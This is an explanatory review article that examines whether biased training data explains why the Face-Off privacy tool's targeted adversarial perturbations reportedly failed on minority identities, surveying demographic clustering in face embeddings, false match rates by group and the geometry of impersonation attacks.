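# Gender, race and targeted adversarial attacks on face embeddings: does biased training data explain why some attacks fail on minority identities?

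## Face embeddings, targeted attacks and the claim to be tested

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies to check travellers, payment apps to approve transactions, and social media platforms to suggest who appears in a photograph. Nearly all current systems depend on a deep neural network that turns a picture of a face into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an embedding. The systems then compare these embeddings rather than the pictures themselves.

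A small, deliberately computed change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can move the embedding so far that the system fails to recognise the person shown or takes them for somebody else. Gao, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a privacy tool that exploits this weakness. In *Face-Off* (2020), they reported that during testing, changes computed for certain members of minorities failed to fool commercial services, and they suggested biased training data as a possible reason.

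### From photograph to identity

A recognition system finds the face in the picture, aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions, and crops it. It then passes the crop through a network and compares the network's outputs. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe this sequence in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*. The crop holds tens of thousands of pixel values, which the networks relevant here reduce to an embedding of 128 or 512 numbers. Training aims above all to place embeddings of the same person close together, whatever the lighting or pose, and embeddings of different people far apart.

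Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, found a direct way to train for this property. Their training examples come in threes: a picture *a* of some person (the anchor), another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing *f* for the network, the loss that training tries to shrink is

$$L = \sum \left[\, \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + m \,\right]_+$$

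where $[z]_+$ stands for *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise, and *m* is a margin, which Schroff and his co-authors set at 0.2. A triplet adds nothing to the loss once the stranger's picture is farther from the anchor than the same person's picture is, by at least the margin. They also scaled every embedding to length one, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere and squared distances run from 0 to 4.

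Two people chosen at random rarely look alike, so most random triplets are easy, and the network learns nothing from them. The FaceNet team instead searched each batch of training pictures for other people whose embeddings were close to the anchor's. The look-alikes in the training set therefore influence which fine distinctions the network learns to make.

Many newer networks instead use an angular-margin loss, which gives each person in the training set a direction on the sphere. The loss makes training harder by adding a fixed angle to the gap between an embedding and its own person's direction. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that researchers who work on hiding faces now use most, according to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026).

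A system can use the network to match faces in two ways. To verify that two pictures show the same person, it measures the distance between their embeddings and declares a match if the distance is below a match threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system accept more pairs that show the same person, but also more pairs that show different people. Operators usually choose the threshold based on the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches. For example, *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses the largest threshold that keeps this rate under one in a thousand.

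To find out who somebody is, the system needs reference photographs of known people. It can average the embeddings of each person's reference photographs into a centroid,

$$c_y = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} f(a),$$

where $A_y$ is the set of reference photographs of person *y*, and then give a new picture the name that belongs to the nearest centroid. The reference photographs are not the training data. A network trained on one set of people can recognise entirely different people, provided that somebody supplies photographs of them. An explanation that blames biased training data is therefore about the faces that shaped *f*, and not about who happens to be in the reference collection.

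### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Suppose a picture *x* shows a person *s*, the source, and somebody adds a change δ to its pixels. In an untargeted attack the only aim is that the system should stop recognising *s*. Under nearest-centroid matching, the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes some other centroid the nearest:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\min_{y} \|c_y - f(x+\delta)\| \neq s.$$

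A targeted attack aims at one chosen other person *t*, the target:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\min_{y} \|c_y - f(x+\delta)\| = t.$$

The formulas contain two kinds of length. The perturbation norm ‖δ‖ measures the change to the picture, usually as a Euclidean length over all pixels, and roughly indicates how visible the change is. The distance to a centroid measures position among the embeddings, and the system's decision depends only on that position. An untargeted attack can end at whichever other identity is easiest to reach. A targeted attack has to reach a particular identity, so its difficulty can depend on where the target lies relative to the source and on whose centroids lie between them. If gender and race affect where people's embeddings lie, they can also affect how hard a given impersonation is.

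Solving either problem exactly is impractical, so attackers replace the condition with a quantity that changes smoothly with the pixels and follow its gradient through the network. This requires the network's parameters, and an attack on a model whose parameters the attacker knows is called a white-box attack. Companies keep the parameters of their face recognition models secret, so an attack on a commercial service is normally black-box. Attackers usually compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and then try the altered picture on the victim, the model they want to fool. If the picture fools the victim too, the perturbation has transferred. Transfer depends on the two models responding similarly to the same change, which isn't guaranteed.

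People can use the same technique to commit fraud or to protect their privacy. Kilany and Mahfouz treat both avoiding recognition and posing as another user as fraud. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging from impersonation in much the same way, but notes that make-up designed for impersonation can also protect privacy. Someone who does not want a platform to tag them in their holiday pictures wants the attack to succeed, and researchers call this use face obfuscation.

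A targeted attack may seem an odd way to protect privacy, since it hides one person by making them match another. Wei and colleagues' definition of privacy protection requires that the altered face match neither the original person nor anybody else. Face-Off's targeted attacks do not meet that standard. The paper opens, for example, with a photograph of Matt Damon altered so that Google's image search returned Leonardo DiCaprio.

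### The Face-Off system

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021), published in a privacy journal, treats the social media platform as the adversary. A user wants to upload a photograph that friends can enjoy and that the platform's filters still handle normally, without the platform attaching the user's name to the face. Face-Off therefore leaves face detection alone and attacks only recognition. It cuts out the face, computes a perturbation, adds it to the face and puts the face back into the picture.

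The team computed perturbations on five surrogate networks and relied on them transferring to the platform's own recognition service. They ruled out repeatedly querying that service because queries cost money and run into rate limits, and the first query would often reveal the face the user wants to hide. Most of the surrogates were variants of FaceNet, trained with the triplet loss or with a centre loss, which pulls each person's embeddings towards a common centre. All five scored between 98.35% and 99.65% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of photographs from the public internet. Four were trained on VGGFace2, a public collection of faces, and one on another collection, CASIA.

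They wrote two loss functions for the attack. The first pulls the altered face towards photographs of the target. The second also pushes it away from photographs of the source, until the difference between the two distances reaches a chosen margin.

A perturbation that barely succeeds on a surrogate often fails on the victim. Gao and colleagues therefore amplify the finished perturbation δ by a factor α greater than one and use *x* + αδ. This takes almost no computing time, and in their tests it improved transfer more than a larger margin did, but it makes the perturbation more visible. They suggest that amplification helps because a perturbed picture lies in a region where the embedding changes more steeply with the pixels.

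Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested their attacks on three commercial services: Microsoft's Azure Face API, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. Each service takes two pictures and returns a confidence score that they show the same person, along with a threshold for declaring a match. Although the perturbations were aimed at a target identity, in the main tests on these services the team compared the altered pictures with pictures of the source, and counted an attack as successful when the service no longer recognised the source. In experiments on their own models, they used the stricter criterion that the altered face must match its intended target.

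The system worked by the looser criterion. Confidence in the match fell below the threshold on all three services as the team amplified the perturbations, although some services required more amplification than others. Pictures made in August 2018 still worked on all three, to varying degrees, when the team resubmitted them in August 2020.

### The demographic observation and its support

The discussion section addresses gender and race in one paragraph. Both seemed to the team to matter for the choice of target in targeted attacks. In every surrogate they used, embeddings of people who share a gender or race were closer together. They also report that for particular identities, "such as those belonging to minorities", even heavy "perturbations do not transfer to the cloud APIs". They write that this "may suggest bias in the training data used by both victim and surrogate models".

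The authors warn that the findings in this discussion are "not conclusive" and reflect their experience with various datasets, models and services. They are less guarded in the paper's conclusion, where they refer to signs of bias against specific sub-populations in both training data and algorithms. The remarks on gender and race seem to have been added late. The discussion section in an earlier version of the preprint, from before the user studies grew from 330 to 423 participants, covers image compression and the system's limitations but does not mention gender or race.

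No table or figure accompanies the observation. Chandrasekaran and his co-authors do not report distances between embeddings or success rates by group. They do not name the identities that resisted or define "minorities". Because they write "such as", some of the identities that resisted may not have belonged to any minority. The paragraph also does not specify whether the perturbations that did not transfer failed to hide the source or failed to produce the target.

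The experiments that the paper reports in detail cannot fill the gap. To choose parameters, the team used photographs of ten celebrities: Matt Damon, Leonardo DiCaprio, Morgan Freeman, Jennifer Lawrence, Meryl Streep, Taylor Swift, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg, Barack Obama and Melania Trump. The only people in this set who are not White are two Black men. Each celebrity served as a source for the nine others, which gives 90 source-target pairs. Every point in the plots is an average over all 90 pairs, so any difference between groups is averaged out. A breakdown by identity might have given a first hint about the role of training data, because the plots show perturbations transferring between two networks with the same architecture and type of loss but trained on different collections of faces.

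The main curves for the commercial services are even narrower in scope, because they all come from one pair, with Damon as the source and DiCaprio as the target, both White men. They are good evidence that perturbations can transfer to the three services, but they provide no information about whether race or gender makes a difference.

Another experiment did send Black faces to the services, and its results fit the remark rather badly. The team took six of the ten celebrities, including Obama and Freeman, formed all 30 pairings, and recorded how often the right person was still among a service's top three matches. With one attack method and the strongest amplification, the average rate was 22% to 24% on Face++, 4% to 6% on Azure and 35% on Rekognition. With the other method, it fell to zero on both Face++ and Azure. Because the average was zero, perturbed pictures of Obama and Freeman must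 also have defeated those two services.

That result shows that "minority faces do not transfer" is too strong as a general reading of what happened in Madison, but it does not refute the observation, which may concern identities outside this small set. Hiding a source identity is also easier than producing a target one. Heavy perturbations can even stop a service from finding a face at all, as Gao and colleagues noticed with the same attack method, and the service then will not name the right person.

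The authors base their explanation on earlier research, which they describe as a thorough investigation of the matter, but they cite only *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. That study is important evidence of unequal accuracy, but it examined gender classification, a different task from recognising individuals, and did not test whether perturbations transfer. Anyone can inspect VGGFace2 and CASIA, but the services trained their models on private data, so outsiders cannot fully check a claim about bias in the training data of "both" sides.

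So the paragraph offers a suggestion, not a result, and it runs together four claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Embeddings of different people lie closer together when those people share gender or race. This is demographic clustering.
2. Clustering changes targeted attacks, by making some targets easier to reach from a given source than others.
3. Perturbations computed for people from minority groups transfer to other models less often than perturbations computed for people from majority groups.
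4. Biased training data is the reason.

The claim about clustering is the easiest to check, since the test requires only a network and labelled photographs. It also matters in practice for Face-Off, because the online version the team built for a user study picked a target whose embedding was similar to the user's. If embeddings cluster by gender and race, this version will tend to disguise women as other women and Black users as other Black people.

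Clustering alone does not imply that perturbations fail to transfer. If anything, impersonation within a tightly packed group should be easier, at least on the surrogate, because each member has many possible targets close by. The explanation therefore needs a further step to link clustering to failed transfer, and another to link training data to either of them. Testing it also requires a definition of "minority". For a claim about training data, the natural definition is a group with few identities in that data, whether or not it is a minority in any country's population.

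Three members of the Face-Off team, Brian Tang, Kassem Fawaz and Somesh Jha, soon did a larger study with Harrison Rosenberg. They computed targeted perturbations for 28,700 pairs of identities, up from 90 pairs of celebrities in the parameter study, and used labels for race and sex to compare the groups directly.

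## Why embeddings of people who share gender or race lie close together

Before studying perturbations, Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether embeddings cluster by gender and race, as Face-Off had noted. Other researchers had already measured this tendency, some of them in commercial software, and several more have done so since. They agree that it exists but agree less about its size. The literature also often confuses it with other properties of embeddings, so it needs an exact definition.

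### What counts as clustering

Let *u* and *v* be the embeddings of two different people, both scaled to length one. Their cosine similarity *u·v* is 1 if the embeddings coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It carries the same information as FaceNet's squared distance, because ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2*u·v*. For two demographic groups *g* and *h*, write *S*(*g*,*h*) for the average similarity over all pairs of different people with one person from each group. Embeddings cluster demographically when people are on average more similar to strangers from their own group than to strangers from the other group, so that *S*(*g*,*g*) and *S*(*h*,*h*) exceed *S*(*g*,*h*). For large groups, the average advantage of own-group pairs has a simple form:

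$$\frac{S(g,g)+S(h,h)}{2} - S(g,h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_g-\mu_h\|^2,$$

where $\mu_g$ is the average embedding of everybody in group *g*. The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the two averages coincide. A network without any clustering by gender would have to give women and men exactly the same average embedding. One should therefore expect some clustering from almost any network, and the useful question is how much.

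Compactness is different from clustering. A group *g* is more compact than a group *h* if its members are more similar to one another than the members of *h* are, that is, if *S*(*g*,*g*) is larger than *S*(*h*,*h*). Women and men could form separate clusters that are equally loose, with no difference in compactness. Face-Off mentions only clustering, which affects majorities and minorities alike. Explaining why minority identities in particular would resist an attack requires a property that differs between groups, and compactness is an obvious candidate.

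The compactness of a group also differs from how tightly the photographs of a single person bunch together. Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) measured both in *DenseFace*. Photographs of one person bunched about equally tightly in all four racial groups, but other people's faces lay more densely around non-Caucasian faces and women's faces. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) reports something similar for Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a test set of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Ethnicity had a small effect on three of the four measures of how tightly a person's photographs bunch and a medium effect on the fourth, while pose and image quality mattered more.

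Many studies train a classifier to predict gender or race from face embeddings, but high accuracy does not prove that embeddings of people who share a gender or race lie close together. For example, if men's embeddings formed two groups on opposite sides of women's, the average embedding could be the same for both genders, yet a classifier with a curved boundary would still tell men and women apart.

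Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, report a real case that comes close to this. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of an ArcFace network and tested them on people who were not in the training data. A neural network identified gender with 95.8% accuracy, averaged over women and men. A linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, reached 65.1%. They then removed everything a linear classifier could use, by a method that in effect makes the average embeddings of women and men coincide in the training data. The linear classifier's accuracy fell to 48.0%, about what guessing would achieve. The neural network's accuracy was still 96.0%, even though the method had removed the kind of difference that produces clustering.

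### Measurements on commercial and open systems

The best evidence on commercial software comes from the Maryland Test Facility, which tests biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) examined five commercial face recognition algorithms and, for comparison, a commercial iris recognition algorithm. The 333 volunteers reported their own race and gender, and most identified as Black or White. Because vendors keep their embeddings secret, the team used more than 21 million similarity scores that the algorithms returned for pairs of images.

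All five face algorithms gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people who shared gender and race, an effect called broad homogeneity. The effect was measured at the 99th percentile of each volunteer's scores against other people, because false matches come from the highest scores. The iris algorithm did not show this effect.

To find out how much of the similarity between people is related to their gender and race, Howard and colleagues averaged the similarity scores for each pair of volunteers, arranged the averages in a 333-by-333 table, and applied principal component analysis. This method breaks the table into patterns called components and ranks them by how much of the variation in the scores they explain. Each component gives every volunteer a value. If an algorithm compared faces only by nose width, the first component would order the volunteers by nose width. A component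 clusters demographically if people of the same gender and race have similar values on it. The team counted clustering as significant if it was stronger than in 99% of trials with randomly shuffled group labels.

In all five face algorithms, the first two components clustered by gender and race, and together they explained between 12% and 27% of the variation. Most later components did not cluster. On average, 14 of the 333 did, compared with about three expected by chance. Across all components, demographic clustering accounted for 10% of the variation in scores, ranging from 6% to 14% between algorithms. In the iris algorithm, only one component clustered, and demographic clustering accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The features most closely tied to gender and race are therefore among the strongest influences on a face algorithm's scores, but most of what distinguishes one person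 from another comes from other features.

The team then rebuilt the score tables without the clustered components. Strangers from the same group no longer stood out as much, but scores for the same person and scores for different people also moved closer together. Howard and colleagues call this loss of separation modest, but their reported ranges for separation, 6.90 to 18.17 before and 5.22 to 2.70 after, do not overlap. Either the loss was considerable or one of the numbers is a misprint.

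Rosenberg and colleagues measured clustering in FaceNet, an open network, by its effect on matching. Using photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and their limit of one false match in a thousand, they recorded the share of same-person pairs that still matched, once with pairs from a single group and once with pairs chosen regardless of group. If strangers within a group lie closer together, the threshold has to be stricter to stay within that limit, so more same-person pairs fail to match.

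| Group | Number of pairs | Share matched, same group only | Share matched, any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 10,000 | 0.962 | 0.968 |
| Female | 5,000 | 0.852 | 0.944 |
| White | 10,000 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Asian | 2,500 | 0.854 | 0.945 |
| Black | 1,240 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| Indian | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every group except the Indian one, which is too small to judge, does worse when all the strangers come from that same group, which shows that members of a group cluster together. The drop ranges from less than one percentage point for men to about nine for women and for Asian people, which suggests that some groups cluster more tightly than others.

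However, a few pairs can strongly affect the figures for the smaller groups. Even if all 2,500 Asian pairs showed different people, the limit of one false match in a thousand would allow only two, so the threshold depends on the two or three most similar pairs of strangers. The area under the curve, which summarizes matching over all thresholds, hardly changes (0.998 against 1.000 for Asian people). Automatic classifiers assigned the race and sex labels.

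*Algorithmic Discrimination* (Serna, Morales and colleagues, 2019) made a larger comparison, using photographs of 24,000 people, with 4,000 men and 4,000 women from each of three broad ancestry groups. These were European, East Asian, and a mixed group that included both sub-Saharan African and South Asian people. The paper compared scores for the group that its better network handled best, men of European ancestry, with scores for the group it handled worst, East Asian women. The two groups had similar score distributions for pairs of photographs of the same person, but very different distributions for pairs of different people. The network therefore did worse on East Asian women almost entirely because their embeddings lay close together, which made it hard to tell one woman from another.

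Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Face Verification*, published the average similarities themselves, for an ArcFace network that they tested on RFW. Within each racial group the average was higher than between that group and the others:

| Group | Average similarity within the group | Average similarity to other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Asian | 0.009 | 0.003 |
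| African | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Indian | 0.032 | 0.003 |

On average, embeddings were more similar between two women (0.007) or two men (0.006) than between a woman and a man (0.004). These differences arose even though the network's training data were roughly balanced by skin tone.

All these averages are smaller than 0.044, the typical deviation from zero of the similarity between two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions. The embeddings of two strangers are nearly at right angles whatever groups they belong to, and the groups overlap heavily. Average compactness also predicts errors imperfectly. Indians were the most compact group in the test by Sarridis and colleagues, yet with the false match rate fixed at 1%, the network recognised 88% of their same-person pairs, compared with 82% for Asians and 80% for Africans.

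Bultygov and his co-authors computed an average embedding for each of 54,000 people, with equal numbers of each race and gender, and found the 128 nearest to each test face. In every racial group, the largest share of these neighbours had the same race as the test face. For Caucasian faces the share was 45%, compared with the 25% expected if race made no difference.

### Groups as subspheres

The shape of a group may matter as well as its position. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) propose that faces with a common attribute, such as gender or race, span a subsphere of the embedding space. A subsphere is the part of a sphere that lies in a flat space of fewer dimensions through its centre, as the equator lies in a plane through the centre of the Earth. They conjecture that for each such attribute there is a subsphere on which almost every point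 is the embedding of a face with that attribute.

To test the conjecture, Kim and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of faces labelled male, female, White or Black in FairFace, a collection of about 110,000 photographs. They fed the components, and mixtures of them, into a model that turns embeddings back into pictures of faces. The generated faces kept the labelled attribute. Kim and colleagues consider the conjecture confirmed, but they judged the faces by eye, and some of what the pictures show may come from the generating model rather than the embeddings.

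They also prove that, for a random point on a sphere in *d* dimensions, the squared cosine similarity to the nearest point of a *k*-dimensional subsphere has expected value *k*/*d*. With *d* = 512 and *k* = 128, this is one quarter, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Many systems accept two faces as the same person at angles of up to about 70 degrees. If the subsphere for women has 128 dimensions, then for a typical man it contains a point that such a system would accept as him.

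A subsphere contains the opposite of each of its points, so two people in a demographic group that lies on one can be as far apart as any two people, unlike in a ball-shaped cluster. If a group filled its subsphere evenly, the average similarity between its members would be zero. The similarities would vary more around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√128 ≈ 0.088 in the example, against 1/√512 ≈ 0.044 for points anywhere on the sphere. Very similar strangers would then be much more common within the group than outside it. So a group can produce many near-matches just because its embeddings vary in fewer directions. That would fit both the tiny averages on RFW and the clear effect that Howard and colleagues found among the highest scores.

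### What t-SNE plots can and cannot show

Papers on this subject often include a plot made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, using a scale adjusted to each point's surroundings. It then arranges the points on the page so that their distances there give similar probabilities. In the plot by Serna and colleagues, the faces form three clusters that closely match the three ancestry groups. Rosenberg and colleagues report separate clusters for each race, and clusters for men and women that a straight line could almost separate. Sarridis and colleagues note that the African, Indian and Asian clusters in their plot look more compact than the Caucasian one.

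The method behind such plots uses no demographic labels, so if points of the same colour end up together, near neighbours probably tend to share a group. The counts by Bultygov and colleagues confirm this.

The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are much less reliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which all pairwise distances are nearly equal, yet the plot shows two distinct clusters. In another example, the data fall into two obvious clusters, apart from one awkwardly placed point, but the plot shows a shapeless blob. The paper also proves that a slight change in the distances can completely change the plot. Face embeddings resemble the first example, because different people's embeddings are nearly at right angles, so the distances between them are nearly equal.

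A t-SNE plot doesn't show how tightly embeddings cluster, because the method adjusts its scale to the local density. The almost straight boundary between men and women in Rosenberg's plot also fits poorly with the 65.1% accuracy of the linear classifier in *TEMPER*, although the two teams used different networks.

### Why networks learn gender and race without labels

Face recognition networks are trained on photographs labelled by identity, not by gender or race, but both are plainly visible in the photographs. According to *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, the physical differences associated with race appear in average face shape and in hair and skin colour. Howard and colleagues mention average differences in nose shape between men and women and between people of different ancestry. Such features change little between photographs of the same person,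 unlike pose, expression and lighting.

Large, stable differences are very useful for reducing the training loss. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of men and women from each of four equally large racial groups. Two different people picked at random then differ in gender, race or both in seven cases out of eight. A network that responded only to gender and race could therefore push most pairs of people apart without separating photographs of the same person.

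Later training is unlikely to undo this. The triplet loss uses a margin of 0.2. Suppose that two photographs of the same woman have a squared distance of 0.5, and that the first is at 0.9 from a photograph of another woman of her race and at 1.6 from a photograph of a man of another race. Both distances exceed 0.5 by more than the margin, so neither stranger contributes to the loss. Moving the man closer or the other woman farther away would not reduce it, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.6 remains.

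FaceNet searches for look-alikes, which concentrates training on difficult pairs, many of which will share gender and race, but this has no further effect on a pair once the margin separates them. The angular-margin losses never reach exactly zero, but a stranger's contribution to them shrinks exponentially as the stranger's similarity to the training face falls, so they too have little further effect on people who are already well separated.

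Öztürk and colleagues give a more general reason why information about gender and race is hard to remove. In the usual datasets, each person has one gender label and one race label, so an embedding that identifies the person with certainty also determines the labels and cannot be statistically independent of them. Removing an attribute completely must therefore reduce recognition accuracy somewhat. In their experiments, the best method for removing gender recognised 82.4% of same-person pairs at a strict threshold once classifiers could predict gender barely better than chance.

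This argument about information does not imply clustering, though. An iris also identifies a person, yet iris scores showed almost no clustering in the Maryland test. Howard and colleagues note that iris cameras also capture the skin around the eye, from which both people and algorithms can determine gender and race. But iris algorithms don't use that skin. They compare the texture of the iris, which forms largely by chance. Clustering therefore depends on which features a system uses. A network trained on whole faces can use the features that vary with gender and race, and for the reasons above it usually will.

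Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out where in the network this begins. They used testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), with skin tone as the concept. They sorted photographs into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin, and used 75 of each type. At every layer, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish the types by the layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. Each classifier yields a direction in which the activations change as a given skin tone becomes more pronounced. They then calculated how a small step in that direction would affect the distance between a face's embedding and the person's centroid. A person's score is the share of their photographs for which this effect is positive.

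For 408 people with a balanced range of skin tones, the scores were high in two fairly early layers. The earlier layer responded to darker skin and the later one to lighter skin. Rosenberg and his co-authors conclude that the network starts to distinguish skin tones in its early layers.

That is plausible, but the probe is weaker evidence than it may seem. They treat any score above zero as a sign that the network relies heavily on skin tone, yet even an arbitrary direction would score above zero, because it would have a positive effect for some photographs. Early layers of image networks commonly respond to colour and brightness in any case. Even if a network is sensitive to skin tone in its early layers, skin tone may not be why it clusters faces by race, since face shape differs as well.

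### From compact groups to false matches

Most systems use the same match threshold for everybody, so a group whose embeddings lie closer together will produce more false matches. The same threshold determines when an attack succeeds.

The table shows each group's false match rate in two 2026 studies, as a multiple of the rate for White or Caucasian faces in the same test. Bultygov's team set the threshold so that one in a thousand pairs of Caucasian strangers matched, then counted false matches in the other groups, using about 50 million pairs per group on RFW. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight recognisers, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use, at a threshold that gave an average false match rate of one in a thousand. The multiples for Geradts are approximate because they are calculated from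 the paper's rounded group averages. BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) is a test set of 800 people.

| Test set and systems | Black or African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, four open networks (Bultygov and colleagues) | 6.7–8.8 | 4.8–7.7 | 5.4–6.0 |
| RB-WebFace, three open networks (Bultygov and colleagues) | 2.7–3.7 | 5.2–10.0 | 4.5–5.2 |
| RFW, average of open networks (Geradts) | 13 | 8 | 9 |
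| BFW, average of open networks (Geradts) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| FairFace, commercial system (Geradts) | 3.5 | 4 (East Asian) | 9 |

White faces have the lowest rate in every row, usually by a wide margin. The order of the other groups depends on the test set. African faces have the highest rate on RFW in both studies, but the lowest of the three non-White groups on the other test sets. A single ranking of groups by compactness would therefore be misleading, as would expecting every minority to behave the same way. Women also had 1.7 to 2.7 times the false match rate of men on BFW.

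Image quality also affects these differences. Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and rendered them as passport photographs, everyday scenes, and stills and video from surveillance cameras. The groups hardly differed on the passport photographs. In the surveillance images, European faces produced almost no false matches, while the rate for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was double or triple the average.

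A statistical correction for quality, gender, age and other attributes reduced the effect of ancestry only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations, so poor quality alone does not explain the gap. The image generator also contributed to the gap by making some groups too uniform. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. With images from a second generator, the bias in the strength of evidence was about half as large. Geradts concludes that synthetic faces reliably show the direction of the bias but not its size.

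The *DenseFace* experiments tie false matches to density more closely. The method replaces cosine similarity with a score that gives the same similarity less weight where the embedding space is crowded. It estimates crowding from the 128 nearest neighbours, without using the race of the person in the photograph. In one network, the false match rates on RFW, relative to the Caucasian rate, fell from 8.8 to 0.9 for African faces, from 7.7 to 0.4 for Asian faces and from 6.0 to 0.6 for Indian faces. Accuracy barely changed in the networks for which the team reports it.

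The near-equality depends on the settings. With 10 neighbours, the African rate dropped to 0.03 times the Caucasian rate, and with 1,024 it stayed at 4.9 times. But correcting for local density alone can remove or even reverse the gap, so density accounts for most of the difference between groups in how easily strangers are confused, though it doesn't explain why some groups are denser.

A test of language models that accept images makes it harder to believe that faces in some groups simply resemble each other more, so that any system would confuse them. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, showed these models pairs of photographs and asked how likely it was that both showed the same person. On one of the two test sets, five of the eight usable models had their highest error rate on Caucasian faces. These models are far less accurate than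 dedicated face recognition networks, and the error rate combines false matches with missed ones. But if the faces alone determined which groups' members are hard to tell apart, the groups' ranking by error rate should not change so much between systems.

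## Targeted attacks within a group and across groups

A targeted attack tries to make a face recognition system match two different people, an error that also happens by accident when embeddings are crowded together. If women's embeddings lie closer to one another than to men's, a woman's photograph should need less alteration to pass as another woman's than as a man's. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this prediction on FaceNet for both sex and race, and largely confirmed it. The difference is small, though, and whether it helps someone evade recognition depends on how the system assigns identities.

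### How far an embedding has to turn

On the sphere of embeddings, an attack has to turn the source's embedding *s* towards the target's embedding *t*. If the system declares a match at a cosine similarity of τ or more, the smallest turn that produces a match is

$$\arccos(s\cdot t)-\arccos(\tau).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that two strangers have a cosine similarity of 0.15 if they belong to the same group and 0 if they do not, and that the match threshold is 0.35. An embedding is then 81.4 degrees from a same-group target and 90 degrees from a target in the other group. A match requires an angle of at most 69.5 degrees, so the embedding must turn by about 12 degrees to match the same-group target and by about 20 degrees to match the other one.

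The direction of this effect is realistic, but its size is exaggerated. All five commercial algorithms that Howard and colleagues tested gave higher scores to strangers of the same gender and race. With the average similarities that Sarridis and colleagues measured on an ArcFace network, and the same threshold, a same-group target is 1.7 degrees closer for Indian faces, about 0.2 degrees closer for women and less than 0.1 degrees closer for Caucasian faces. A target picked at random from one's own group should therefore be only slightly easier to reach.

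Clustering should matter more when the target is the most similar person available than when faces are paired at random. In the subsphere example from the previous section, similarities between strangers had a standard deviation of 0.088 within the group and 0.044 on the sphere as a whole. The most similar of 1,000 candidates would typically have a similarity of about 0.29 within the group and 0.14 outside it, so the attack would have to turn the embedding by about 4 and 12 degrees, respectively. The online version of Face-Off chose a target similar to the user, so this should apply to its users.

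These angles describe embeddings, while the attacker pays in pixels. The two are linked by

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{L},$$

where *L* is the most that the embedding can move per unit of pixel change in the neighbourhood of the picture. In the illustration, the embedding moves a distance of 0.21 to match the same-group target and 0.36 to match the other. With the same *L*, the lower limit on the perturbation is 42% smaller for the same-group target. But *L* can vary from face to face. If a network responds more strongly to changes in some group's faces, their perturbations can be smaller even when the embeddings have just as far to go, so a difference in perturbation norms between two groups of sources is not a direct measure of distance.

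### What counts as success

The turns calculated above are enough to fool a phone or a passport gate, which only applies a match threshold, so being close to the target helps the attacker. However, after a turn of 12 degrees, the altered face in the illustration still has a similarity of 0.98 to the attacker's original face, so it matches both people and does not hide the attacker. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that most altered faces that passed as their targets on a black-box model also matched the original person.

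A photo-tagging service that picks the nearest centroid is harder to fool, because the embedding must end up closer to the target's centroid than to the source's. If both centroids have length one and the embedding starts at the source's centroid, it must move more than half the angle between them. In the illustration, half the angle is 41 degrees for the same-group target and 45 degrees for the target in a different group, so the advantage of staying within the group shrinks from 8 degrees to 4.

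Other people's centroids could also get in the way. At the halfway point the embedding points along *s* + *t*, so a bystander *u* is nearer than the target only if

$$u\cdot s+u\cdot t \;>\; 1+s\cdot t.$$

For a bystander from the same group, the left-hand side is 0.30 and the right-hand side is 1.15. Crowding therefore does not hinder an attack that moves straight towards its target, unless the bystander is nearly a double. Real perturbations only partly control the direction, however, and on a victim model the embedding may land far from where it was aimed. In a dense group, there are then more wrong people it could match. The parameter tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the altered face could be matched to only ten celebrities.

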